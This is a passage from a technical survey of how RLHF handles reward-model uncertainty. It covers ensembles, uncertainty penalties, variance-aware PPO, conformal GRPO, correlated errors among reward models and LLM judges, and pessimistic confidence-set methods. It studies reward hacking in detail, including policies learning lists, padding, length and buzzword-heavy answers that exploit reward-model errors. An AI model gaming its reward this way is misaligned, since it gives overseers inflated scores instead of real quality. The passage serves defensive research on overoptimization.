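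The estimated variance also has a typical relative error of 71% with five members and Gaussian scores, so even a perfectly chosen $\lambda$ would multiply a very rough estimate. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian rule as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when $\beta$ is small. In the example with two critics, that advice is safe only if $\beta$ is large.

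The last column of the table comes from nearly the same algebra with the opposite sign:

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}(x,y)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

This version has no adversary. In the exact solution of the training objective, a response's weight is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Someone who doesn't know $r$ might reasonably average that weight over the possible rewards, but the highest rewards dominate the average. If $r$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, averaging is equivalent to scoring the response at $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. A response that all ten members scored 1 would lose to the suspect response under this rule and beat it under the pessimistic one. The algebra is no basis for choosing between the two rules. The reason to choose pessimism is that a bonus for uncertainty would help an optimizer find overrated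 responses.

### Tests since 2025

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, change the KL penalty and leave the reward alone. Their variance-aware version of PPO multiplies the penalty for each response by the estimated variance of its reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\hat R(x,y)-\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

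The policy can move freely where the reward is well known but has to stay near the starting policy where it isn't. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\hat R(x,y)-\nu}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}-1$$

where the constant $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. (Banerjee and colleagues leave out $\nu$ in their statement of the solution, which would make the policy depend on where the reward scale has its zero.) An uncertainty penalty pushes an uncertain response down. Here a large variance mostly keeps the response's probability from moving far in either direction.

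The researchers trained 80 policies with variance-aware PPO and 80 with ordinary PPO for each combination of models, enough to measure how often training makes a policy worse. In one test, they used ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. The ten were trained on the same data with the same settings, yet gave widely different scores to a plain factual answer about who created Superman. Ordinary PPO produced a policy worse than the starting one in 29% of runs, compared with 5% for variance-aware PPO. The average true reward was 0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 for variance-aware PPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

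The tests with larger policies, including the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, show the same pattern. The share of runs that ended below the starting policy fell from 36% to 7% in the most favorable case, and it fell from 48% to 41% in the least favorable case for Mistral. Average rewards were again indistinguishable. These tests are less informative about reward models because they didn't use a trained ensemble. Another language model gave each response a range of plausible scores, the training reward was a random draw from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint. The method was therefore given the exact variance of an error that was zero on average, which no reward model can provide. Multiplying the penalty by the variance may also have made it larger overall, so part of the extra consistency could come from policies that stayed closer to the starting policy.

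More recent methods build uncertainty into group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has replaced PPO in many systems. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so one inaccurate score can affect the whole group. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, but a padded one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group's average to 9. After standardization, the good answer gets −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, so training discourages the good answer.

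Pan, Yang and colleagues use a reward model that predicts a range of quantiles for each reward instead of a single score. Conformal prediction then uses held-out examples to set the width of an interval that should contain the true reward with a chosen probability. GRPO gives less weight to responses with wide intervals when it compares the responses in a group. They report better calibration, less reward hacking and better final responses than standard GRPO on three preference datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a related filter that reduces a reward when either the ensemble's members or the human annotators disagree about it.

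The conformal method has stricter data requirements than the others. Its training loss compares the predicted quantiles with a numerical reward for each response, which a choice between two responses doesn't provide. Its guarantee also assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. Optimizing the policy moves its responses away from that distribution, and the width of the interval then depends on how the network extrapolates.

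## The case that reward models share the errors that matter

An ensemble of reward models gives no protection against bad responses that all its members overrate equally. Sceptics of transferring these methods argue that optimization tends to find such responses. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) contains the main evidence for this view, collected at about the same time as Coste and colleagues ran their more encouraging experiment.

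### Twenty-five reward models for each task

A reward model gets most of its knowledge of language from pretraining, the first stage, in which a network learns to predict missing text. To test how much this stage matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for every size and task.

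The experiments used three tasks. For the first two, replying helpfully in a conversation and summarizing Reddit posts, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For the third, summarizing news articles without contradicting them, the reward models learned from labels on single examples.

On held-out data, the 25 models performed almost identically. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They disagreed much more on optimized outputs. The researchers used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries and scored its choice with the others. An unselected summary scored 0.67 on average. The selected summaries averaged 2.88 under the model that picked them, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. The gain over an unselected summary was therefore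 89% as large under models with the same pretraining as under the model that picked the summaries, and 76% as large under models with different pretraining. A fine-tune ensemble, whose members all start from one pretrained network, would miss much of this disagreement.

Two reward models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for models with the same pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. This part of the study favors ensembles because it shows that reward models disagree more as the policy moves away from its starting point.

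### How much the ensembles helped

Eisenstein and colleagues compared fine-tune ensembles with pretrain ensembles, whose five members each had their own pretraining. They trained the reward models with a small extra term that made the members' scores comparable. A larger T5 reward model then served as the judge. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the judge preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. With reward models of the largest size, the results were:

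| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Conversation, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The conservative rules beat the mean only on Reddit summaries with smaller reward models, and only slightly. But 64 draws correspond to a divergence of about 3.2, far less than the 8.4 that Coste and colleagues reached, so there may have been few badly overrated responses for a penalty to remove.

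Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further. A lower KL coefficient lets the policy move further from where it started. The following scores come from the judge, for the conversation task with the smallest reward models.

| Reward used for training | KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
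| Fine-tune ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every kind of ensemble delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it. Subtracting the standard deviation helped the fine-tune ensemble slightly at the weakest KL penalty but hurt the pretrain ensemble a lot. With larger reward models, the judge's scores for pretrain ensembles didn't decline within the tested range.

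That last result may be too favorable, because the judge had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models and could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still did better than single models, but PaLM 2's verdicts showed more overoptimization than the first judge's scores.

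Coste and colleagues' results probably differ largely because they flipped labels at random, which doesn't push the reward models towards any particular kind of response the way human annotators' mistakes can.

### Failures that no ensemble caught

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways the trained policies' outputs had drifted far from both the starting policy and the training data. They found five, and pretrain ensembles prevented none of them.

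In the conversation task, the policy learned to answer with lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training comparisons were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's replies were. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. News summaries became shorter and lost most of their numbers.

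These failures don't all have the same cause. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimization pushed both far beyond anything in the data. Their choices gave almost no evidence for favoring lists, so the reward models' preference for them must have come from elsewhere, such as pretraining or the way the networks generalize. A short news summary without figures is less likely to contradict its source, so the reward models may have scored it correctly. In that case, the fault lies in rewarding consistency alone, and a better estimate of uncertainty wouldn't help.

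Eisenstein and colleagues explain the members' agreement on such unusual outputs by pointing to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two responses are hard to rank, but underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose five reward models trained on short summaries have learned to add an average of 0.05 to the reward for each extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between models. Ten extra words then raise the average score by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a hundred raise it by 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Disagreement grows tenfold, but so does the supposed gain, so the mean minus one standard deviation still rises with every word. Even if the penalty were half the variance instead, the policy would keep adding words until it reached 2,000 extra.

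A Gaussian process like PILCO's doesn't extrapolate a trend in this way. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend looking for methods that explicitly account for distance from the training data, and warn that dropout may fail in the same way as ensembles.

### Shared and independent error

The difference between errors that averaging removes and errors that it leaves can be written in two lines. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the error of ensemble member $j$ into a part $c$ that all members share and a part $u_j$ of its own, so that $\varepsilon_j=c+u_j$. If these parts are independent and the ensemble has $J$ members, then

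$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\varepsilon)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the error of the mean score and disagreement is the variance of the members' scores.

If the shared and independent parts of the error each have a variance of 1, a single reward model has an error variance of 2. Averaging five models divides the independent variance by five but leaves the shared variance unchanged, so the total falls to 1.2. Averaging 100 models would lower it only to 1.01. If the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good responses were chosen, its score would be too high by about 4.6 with one reward model, 3.6 with five and 3.3 with 100.

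The formula for disagreement doesn't include the shared error. With five members the expected disagreement is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if the shared error were a hundred times larger. A penalty on disagreement therefore doesn't change with the shared error.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method using only the scores can avoid this problem. If five reward models all score answers with lists one point higher than the same answers in plain paragraphs, either lists really are one point better or all five models are wrong by one point. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two. This applies to the mean, the minimum, the uncertainty penalty and the general formula that Hahami and colleagues derived for all three. Distinguishing the cases requires outside evidence, such as new human judgments or problems with answers that a program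 can check, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### What a growing ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out what errors in the reward do to the policy. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one and $\varepsilon=\hat r-r$ the error. In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, a response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Since $e^{\hat r/\beta}=e^{r/\beta}e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, the policy for the learned reward is

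$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\pi^*(y\mid x)\,w(x,y),\qquad w(x,y)=\frac{e^{\varepsilon(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{\varepsilon/\beta}\big]}$$

where $\pi^*$ is now the ideal policy, the one for the true reward. Each response's probability is multiplied by an exponential of its error, a change known as an exponential tilt. Because the weights $w$ average to one under $\pi^*$, the loss in true reward is

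$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]=-\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r,\,w)$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues state this result in a longer form, as a covariance under the starting policy. If the error is the same for every response to a prompt, all the weights are one and there is no loss. The loss is large when the responses with the most inflated scores have low true rewards.

For example, suppose the starting policy writes a good response, worth 1, half the time and a bad one, worth 0, the other half. The reward model scores the good response correctly but gives the bad one 1.5. With $\beta=10$, the policy barely moves and loses 0.04 compared with the ideal one. With $\beta=1$, it loses 0.35. With $\beta=0.1$, it writes the bad response more than 99% of the time and loses 0.99. The weight on the error grows exponentially as $\beta$ falls, but the loss can't exceed the range of the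 true reward.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat the members of an ensemble as independent draws from one training procedure. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward over all the models the procedure could produce. They prove that the gap in true reward between the policy for the mean of $n$ members and the policy for $\bar r$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If the members' errors cancel on average, then $\bar r=r$ and the ensemble approaches the ideal policy. If the procedure tends to produce models that overrate lists, $\bar r$ overrates them too, and adding members brings the policy closer to one that favors lists too much.

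The theorem doesn't establish how many ensemble members are enough. In the worst case, the constant in front of the rate is $e^{2m/\beta}/\beta$, where $m$ is the size of the largest reward. For $m=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about $10^{44}$. The paper contains no experiments with ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results remain the evidence that real reward models have such a shared bias.

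### Why reward models have more in common than dynamics models

The members of a robotics ensemble normally start from random weights in every layer, whereas the reward models in an ensemble like Coste and colleagues' all start from one pretrained network. If that network represents a tidy list and a well-organized answer in much the same way, every reward model built on it is likely to give them similar scores.

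Shared labels are a separate problem. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, note that tired or confused annotators may fall back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points or politeness. A reward model that learns to reward length from such labels has fit them correctly. Training five models on the same labels will produce five that reward length, and more labels from the same annotators would only make them more confident. A faulty sensor can similarly cause the same error in every member of an ensemble of dynamics models. But an engineer can check a position sensor with a tape measure, and no comparable instrument exists for the quality of an essay.

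Separate pretraining runs remove only some of the errors that reward models share. The members of Eisenstein and colleagues' pretrain ensembles still had the same architecture, source of web text and set of human comparisons, and this was enough for all five members to reward the same flaws in responses.

### More diverse ensembles

Defenders of ensembles can accept all of this and still argue that the members should be more different. On Reddit summaries, moving from a single model to a fine-tune ensemble raised the win rate by 2 points, and moving from there to a pretrain ensemble raised it by a further 2.7. Pretraining five large language models just to score responses would be extremely expensive, but developers could fine-tune existing models from different companies.

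However, sharing parameters saves memory and compute. Designs with several heads on one backbone, or with small LoRA corrections, share almost all of them. WARM ("weight averaged reward models") goes furthest. Ramé and colleagues fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained network, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and sometimes the exact starting checkpoint. They then average the models' parameters into a single network, which needs no more memory or compute to run than one reward model. Averaging works because the shared pretraining keeps the networks close together, and it would not work for networks trained from scratch.

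In experiments on Reddit summaries, a policy trained with the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single model. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimization further but didn't raise peak performance.

Their analysis of a simplified two-layer network explains both the success and its limit. If a training run learns a given feature with probability $p$, averaging the models' scores gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$, and averaging their parameters gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore shrinks to 0.2 when scores are averaged and to 0.04 when parameters are averaged, but a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on length, the averaged one probably will too. WARM also requires its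 members to share an architecture and pretraining, and it produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

The best recent evidence on how much models from different companies would help comes from language models used as judges, which developers prompt to evaluate responses or answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a smaller set on rating résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

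A panel of $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ provides about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families and found an average correlation of 0.39 on the main task, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. On a test with pairs of responses, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

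*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that even the strongest models from competing companies tend to make the same errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better response 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their effective number was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding a judge that differed from an existing one only in its training seed raised the effective number by just 0.11. The correlation between the errors of strong models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strongest alone, because the small models were so much less accurate.

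These correlations may overstate the problem. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the right answer appears to make the same error, and a few wrong labels matter a lot when judges are 92% accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, but couldn't separate shared training from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters. No one in these studies trained a policy against the judges.

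*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four language models from different developers, including the model being trained, to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability the judges gave to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. This reward was smoother than a single judge's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The judges were general language models, not reward models trained on comparisons, but they were about as diverse as a small ensemble can easily be, and the policy still learned to exploit errors that raised their average.

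The defenders can still reply that partial protection can be worthwhile. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems, then checked the choices against the correct answers. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points on average and made the winning scores less inflated. Selecting by the minimum score or with an uncertainty penalty gave a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10% for the plain mean, a difference well within chance. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%.

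## The case for pessimism over whole reward functions

An ensemble contains only the few reward functions that training happened to produce. If all of them overrate answers written as lists, a penalty on their disagreement won't help. But the comparisons may be equally compatible with other functions, including some that give lists no credit at all. Supporters of the third view therefore keep the principle of pessimism and drop the penalty on individual responses. They collect every reward function that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and call this collection the confidence set $\mathcal C$. They judge a policy by its smallest advantage over a reference under any function in the set, and choose the policy for which this smallest advantage is largest:

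$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal C}\;\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]\big)$$

The reference can be the starting policy or a collection of acceptable responses. The formula requires a reference because comparisons only reveal differences in reward. If the reference is itself an available policy, it also provides a safety guarantee. Choosing it would give an advantage of zero under every reward function in the set, so the chosen policy's smallest advantage can't be negative. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the reference, as long as the true reward function is in the set.

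### The confidence set for a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the case in which the reward is linear in fixed features. As with the Bayesian linear head, a response's reward is $\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is its embedding and $\theta$ the unknown weights. The comparisons enter through the covariance of feature differences:

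$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i^{+}-z_i^{-})(z_i^{+}-z_i^{-})^\top$$

This matrix is large in directions in which the compared responses often differed and zero in directions in which they never did.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that maximize the likelihood of the annotators' choices, and $\theta^*$ the true weights. Two facts limit the distance between them. The loss curves upwards around $\theta^*$ at a rate of at least $\gamma\Sigma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope that the logistic function can have for the permitted rewards. And the slope of the loss at $\theta^*$ comes only from randomness in the labels, which averages out as $n$ grows. A small slope and a known curvature mean that the minimum can't be far away. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

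$$(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\le b^2,\qquad b=\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant. (If the comparisons leave some direction untested, the full version adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$ and enlarges $b$ slightly.) The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, narrow in well-tested directions and long in poorly tested ones.

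The factor $1/\gamma$ can be large. When all rewards are nearly equal, $\gamma$ is 0.25, but when they can differ by 4 units, it is 0.018 and the radius $b$ is 14 times larger. This happens because an annotator who almost always prefers the better response reveals little about how much better it is.

Now let $g$ be the policy's feature shift, meaning its average embedding minus the reference's. The policy's advantage under weights $\theta$ is $\theta^\top g$. To find the smallest advantage in the ellipsoid, write $\theta=\hat\theta+\Sigma^{-1/2}u$, where the vector $u$ has length at most $b$. The advantage becomes $\hat\theta^\top g+u^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}g$, which is smallest when $u$ points directly against $\Sigma^{-1/2}g$:

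$$\min_{\theta}\;\theta^\top g=\hat\theta^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}$$

The penalty is the length of the feature shift, measured on a scale that stretches the directions in which data are scarce.

Suppose one feature counts worked examples in a response and another counts jokes. The covariance is diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.04. This would happen if every compared pair differed by one worked example but only one pair in 25 differed by a joke. The fitted weights are 0.5 and 0.8, and the radius is 0.2. Two candidate responses each add one thing to the reference answer:

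| | Adds a worked example | Adds a joke |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted advantage | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Penalty | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Lower bound | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Maximizing the fitted reward selects the joke, but a pessimistic chooser selects the worked example because the data are compatible with a joke being worth anywhere from −0.2 to 1.8. If four pairs in 25 had differed by a joke and the radius were unchanged, the lower bounds for the joke and the worked example would be equal.

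### One worst case for the whole policy

An ensemble penalty lowers each response's score separately, as if a different reward function could be correct for every response. The adversary in Hahami and colleagues' general formula can also lower each score separately. With a confidence set, a single reward function has to apply to everything the policy writes.

Pessimism over whole reward functions can give a much smaller penalty than penalizing each response separately. Suppose a policy adds a joke to half of its answers and removes one from the other half. Whatever a joke is worth, the gains and losses cancel, so the average feature shift and the penalty are both zero. In the example above, separate penalties on the responses would average 1.0. Zhang and colleagues, whose lightweight uncertainty estimate uses a reward model's last layer, prove the general result from the triangle inequality.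 The length of the average shift is never greater than the average length of the individual shifts, so pessimism over whole functions is never more conservative than separate penalties.

The result also depends on how errors are related across prompts. Banerjee and colleagues' theory for variance-aware PPO likewise starts from a penalty on the whole policy's shift, but it assumes that errors on different responses are independent. If a policy changes its answers to 1,000 prompts and each change has an independent uncertainty of 1, the uncertainty of the average change is only about 0.03. If all 1,000 changes add a joke and the uncertainty is about the value of jokes, the uncertainty of the average stays at 1. Features let a confidence set represent this kind of shared error, which ensembles miss.

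### Why maximum likelihood can fail

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which maximum likelihood leads to a bad policy however many comparisons there are. It has four possible responses and two relevant features:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of the $n$ comparisons, one is between B and C and the rest are between A and B. C is better than B by one unit, but under the Bradley–Terry model B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When B wins, the comparison is the only evidence about the left-hand feature, and it suggests that the feature helps. Maximum likelihood then gives the feature a positive weight, so A scores higher than D, and B scores higher than C. The policy chooses A or B and loses at least 1.0 compared with D. More comparisons between A and B don't correct this, because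 A and B have the same value of that feature.

The pessimistic version uses C, whose features are all zero, as the reference. D differs from C only in the right-hand feature, which the comparisons between A and B measure well, so its penalty shrinks as the data grow. The penalties for A and B don't shrink, because they also differ from C in the left-hand feature, which only one comparison measures. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, while the average loss from maximum likelihood stays above 0.1 for every $n$. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the $\Sigma$-weighted error of the fitted weights fell steadily as comparisons were added, but the policy based on those weights didn't improve. Nearly every comparison was between A and B, so a model could predict the data well and still be wrong about B and C.

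The example also shows how this approach differs from an ensemble. Five linear reward models trained on all of these comparisons would have the same loss with the same minimum, so they would all rank B above C regardless of random seed. Bootstrapping could produce disagreement, because about 37% of resampled datasets would leave out the misleading comparison, but the confidence set represents the uncertainty about that ranking without relying on random resampling.

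### Coverage for preference data

The three-step argument behind MOPO's guarantee works here too. If the true weights are in the ellipsoid, then for any policy $\pi$ with feature shift $g_\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-2b\sqrt{g_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}g_\pi}$$

The data only have to cover one good policy, but coverage means something different for comparisons than for robot transitions. It depends on whether the comparisons test the differences that separate a good policy from the reference. Nobody compared response D with anything, yet the data cover it well because D differs from C in the same way that A differs from B. Response B has poor coverage relative to C, even though it appears in every comparison.

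The choice of reference therefore matters. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons between these responses can't determine the weight of the feature they share. The penalty on the response (1, 1) can be arbitrarily large if the reference is the zero vector, but it is at most $b$ if the reference is (1, 0). As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

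Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a definition of coverage that doesn't require linear rewards. For any candidate function $r$, let $e_r$ be its error about the difference in reward between two responses. The coverage coefficient of a policy is

$$C_\pi=\sup_{r}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\text{ref}}\big[e_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e_r(y,y')^2\big]}}$$

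or zero if that is larger. It is the worst ratio between a function's average error about the policy and its typical error on the compared pairs. A large value means that some function could fit the comparisons well and still badly misjudge the policy. With unrestricted linear rewards, the coefficient equals $\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}$. It is 1 for the response with the worked example and 5 for the one with the joke.

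### Scoring responses with the worst-case weights

Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), the training method of Zhang and colleagues, applies the linear formula to a real reward model. It keeps the trained network fixed and considers only uncertainty in the weights of the last layer. For each policy it uses the weights

$$\theta_{\text{worst}}=\hat\theta-\frac{b\,M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}$$

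where $M$ takes the place of $\Sigma$. It scores every response with these weights and updates the policy with PPO. In the earlier example, if the policy has moved towards jokes, the worst-case weight of a joke is −0.2 and each joke lowers the score. No ensemble is needed, and the formula gives the minimum directly.

For an infinitely wide network, Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy maximizes a lower bound on its advantage if the true weights are within the radius. But the matrix $M$ sums individual embeddings instead of differences within pairs, so the confidence set can be too narrow in a direction that no comparison tested and may exclude the true weights.

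In a test with a gold reward model and no KL penalty, PPO overoptimized on both dialogue and Reddit summaries, while AdvPO kept the gold score high. Zhang and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter policies with reward models based on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases in which its verdict was a tie or changed with the order. AdvPO's results on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts were as follows, with ties left out:

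| Opponent of AdvPO | Dialogue: wins–losses | Summaries: wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31%–20% | 75%–18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%–25% | 55%–39% |
| PPO with a penalty on each response | 36%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

Much of the improvement on summaries came from the reference responses, which were high-quality in that dataset. The fairest test of pessimism compares AdvPO with PPO that also had reference responses. AdvPO won on both tasks, but with so few prompts either result alone could plausibly be due to chance. The method that penalized each response separately used the same uncertainty estimate as AdvPO but apparently no reference responses, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the benefit of using one worst case for the whole policy.

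### An imitation loss that does the adversary's work

Searching a confidence set is much harder when the reward is a full neural network. Liu and colleagues avoid the search by replacing the hard boundary of the set with a cost for fitting the comparisons badly:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\kappa\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}$$

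Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual loss on the comparisons, $\kappa$ sets the strength of the pessimism, and the base is a distribution of reference responses. The adversary can lower the policy's advantage only by choosing a reward function that fits the annotators' choices less well.

Under certain conditions, the maximum and the minimum can change places. The best policy for a given reward is then the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

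$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same substitution to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In Liu and colleagues' objective, the terms with $Z$ cancel and leave

$$\min_{\pi}\Big\{\kappa\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{base}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}$$

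plus a constant. The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the base responses. Developers had already been adding such a term to DPO, and this derivation shows that it acts as a form of pessimism. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

Their smallest example has three responses, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the best response beat the middle one. The starting policy produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.675. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the middle response has probability zero, no matter how the probability is split between the other two. One solution gives half the probability to the worst response, which was not part of the comparison, and has an average reward of 0.5. Imitating the preferred response puts all the probability on the best one.

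Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss compared with any covered policy. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons, but it also contains the factor $(1+e^{R})^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R=5$, perfect coverage and generously low values for the other terms, the bound falls below 5, the largest possible loss, only after about 30 million comparisons. The theorem shows which policies the data have to cover, but its bound is too loose to guarantee the outcome of a real training run.

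The tests used two families of 7-billion-parameter chat models. GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56% of the time in one family and 54% in the other. With 150 examples per family, both results are within the range of chance. RPO also scored slightly higher in every case on two standard chat benchmarks. The probability of producing the preferred training responses fell during training with DPO, and fell less with RPO. This is weak evidence for pessimism because RPO's added loss directly raises that probability.

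### Replacing the KL penalty

Zhu and colleagues suggested that keeping a policy close to its starting point is a rough form of pessimism. According to Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose, and they recommend the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]-1$$

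Its connection to uncertainty takes one line. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

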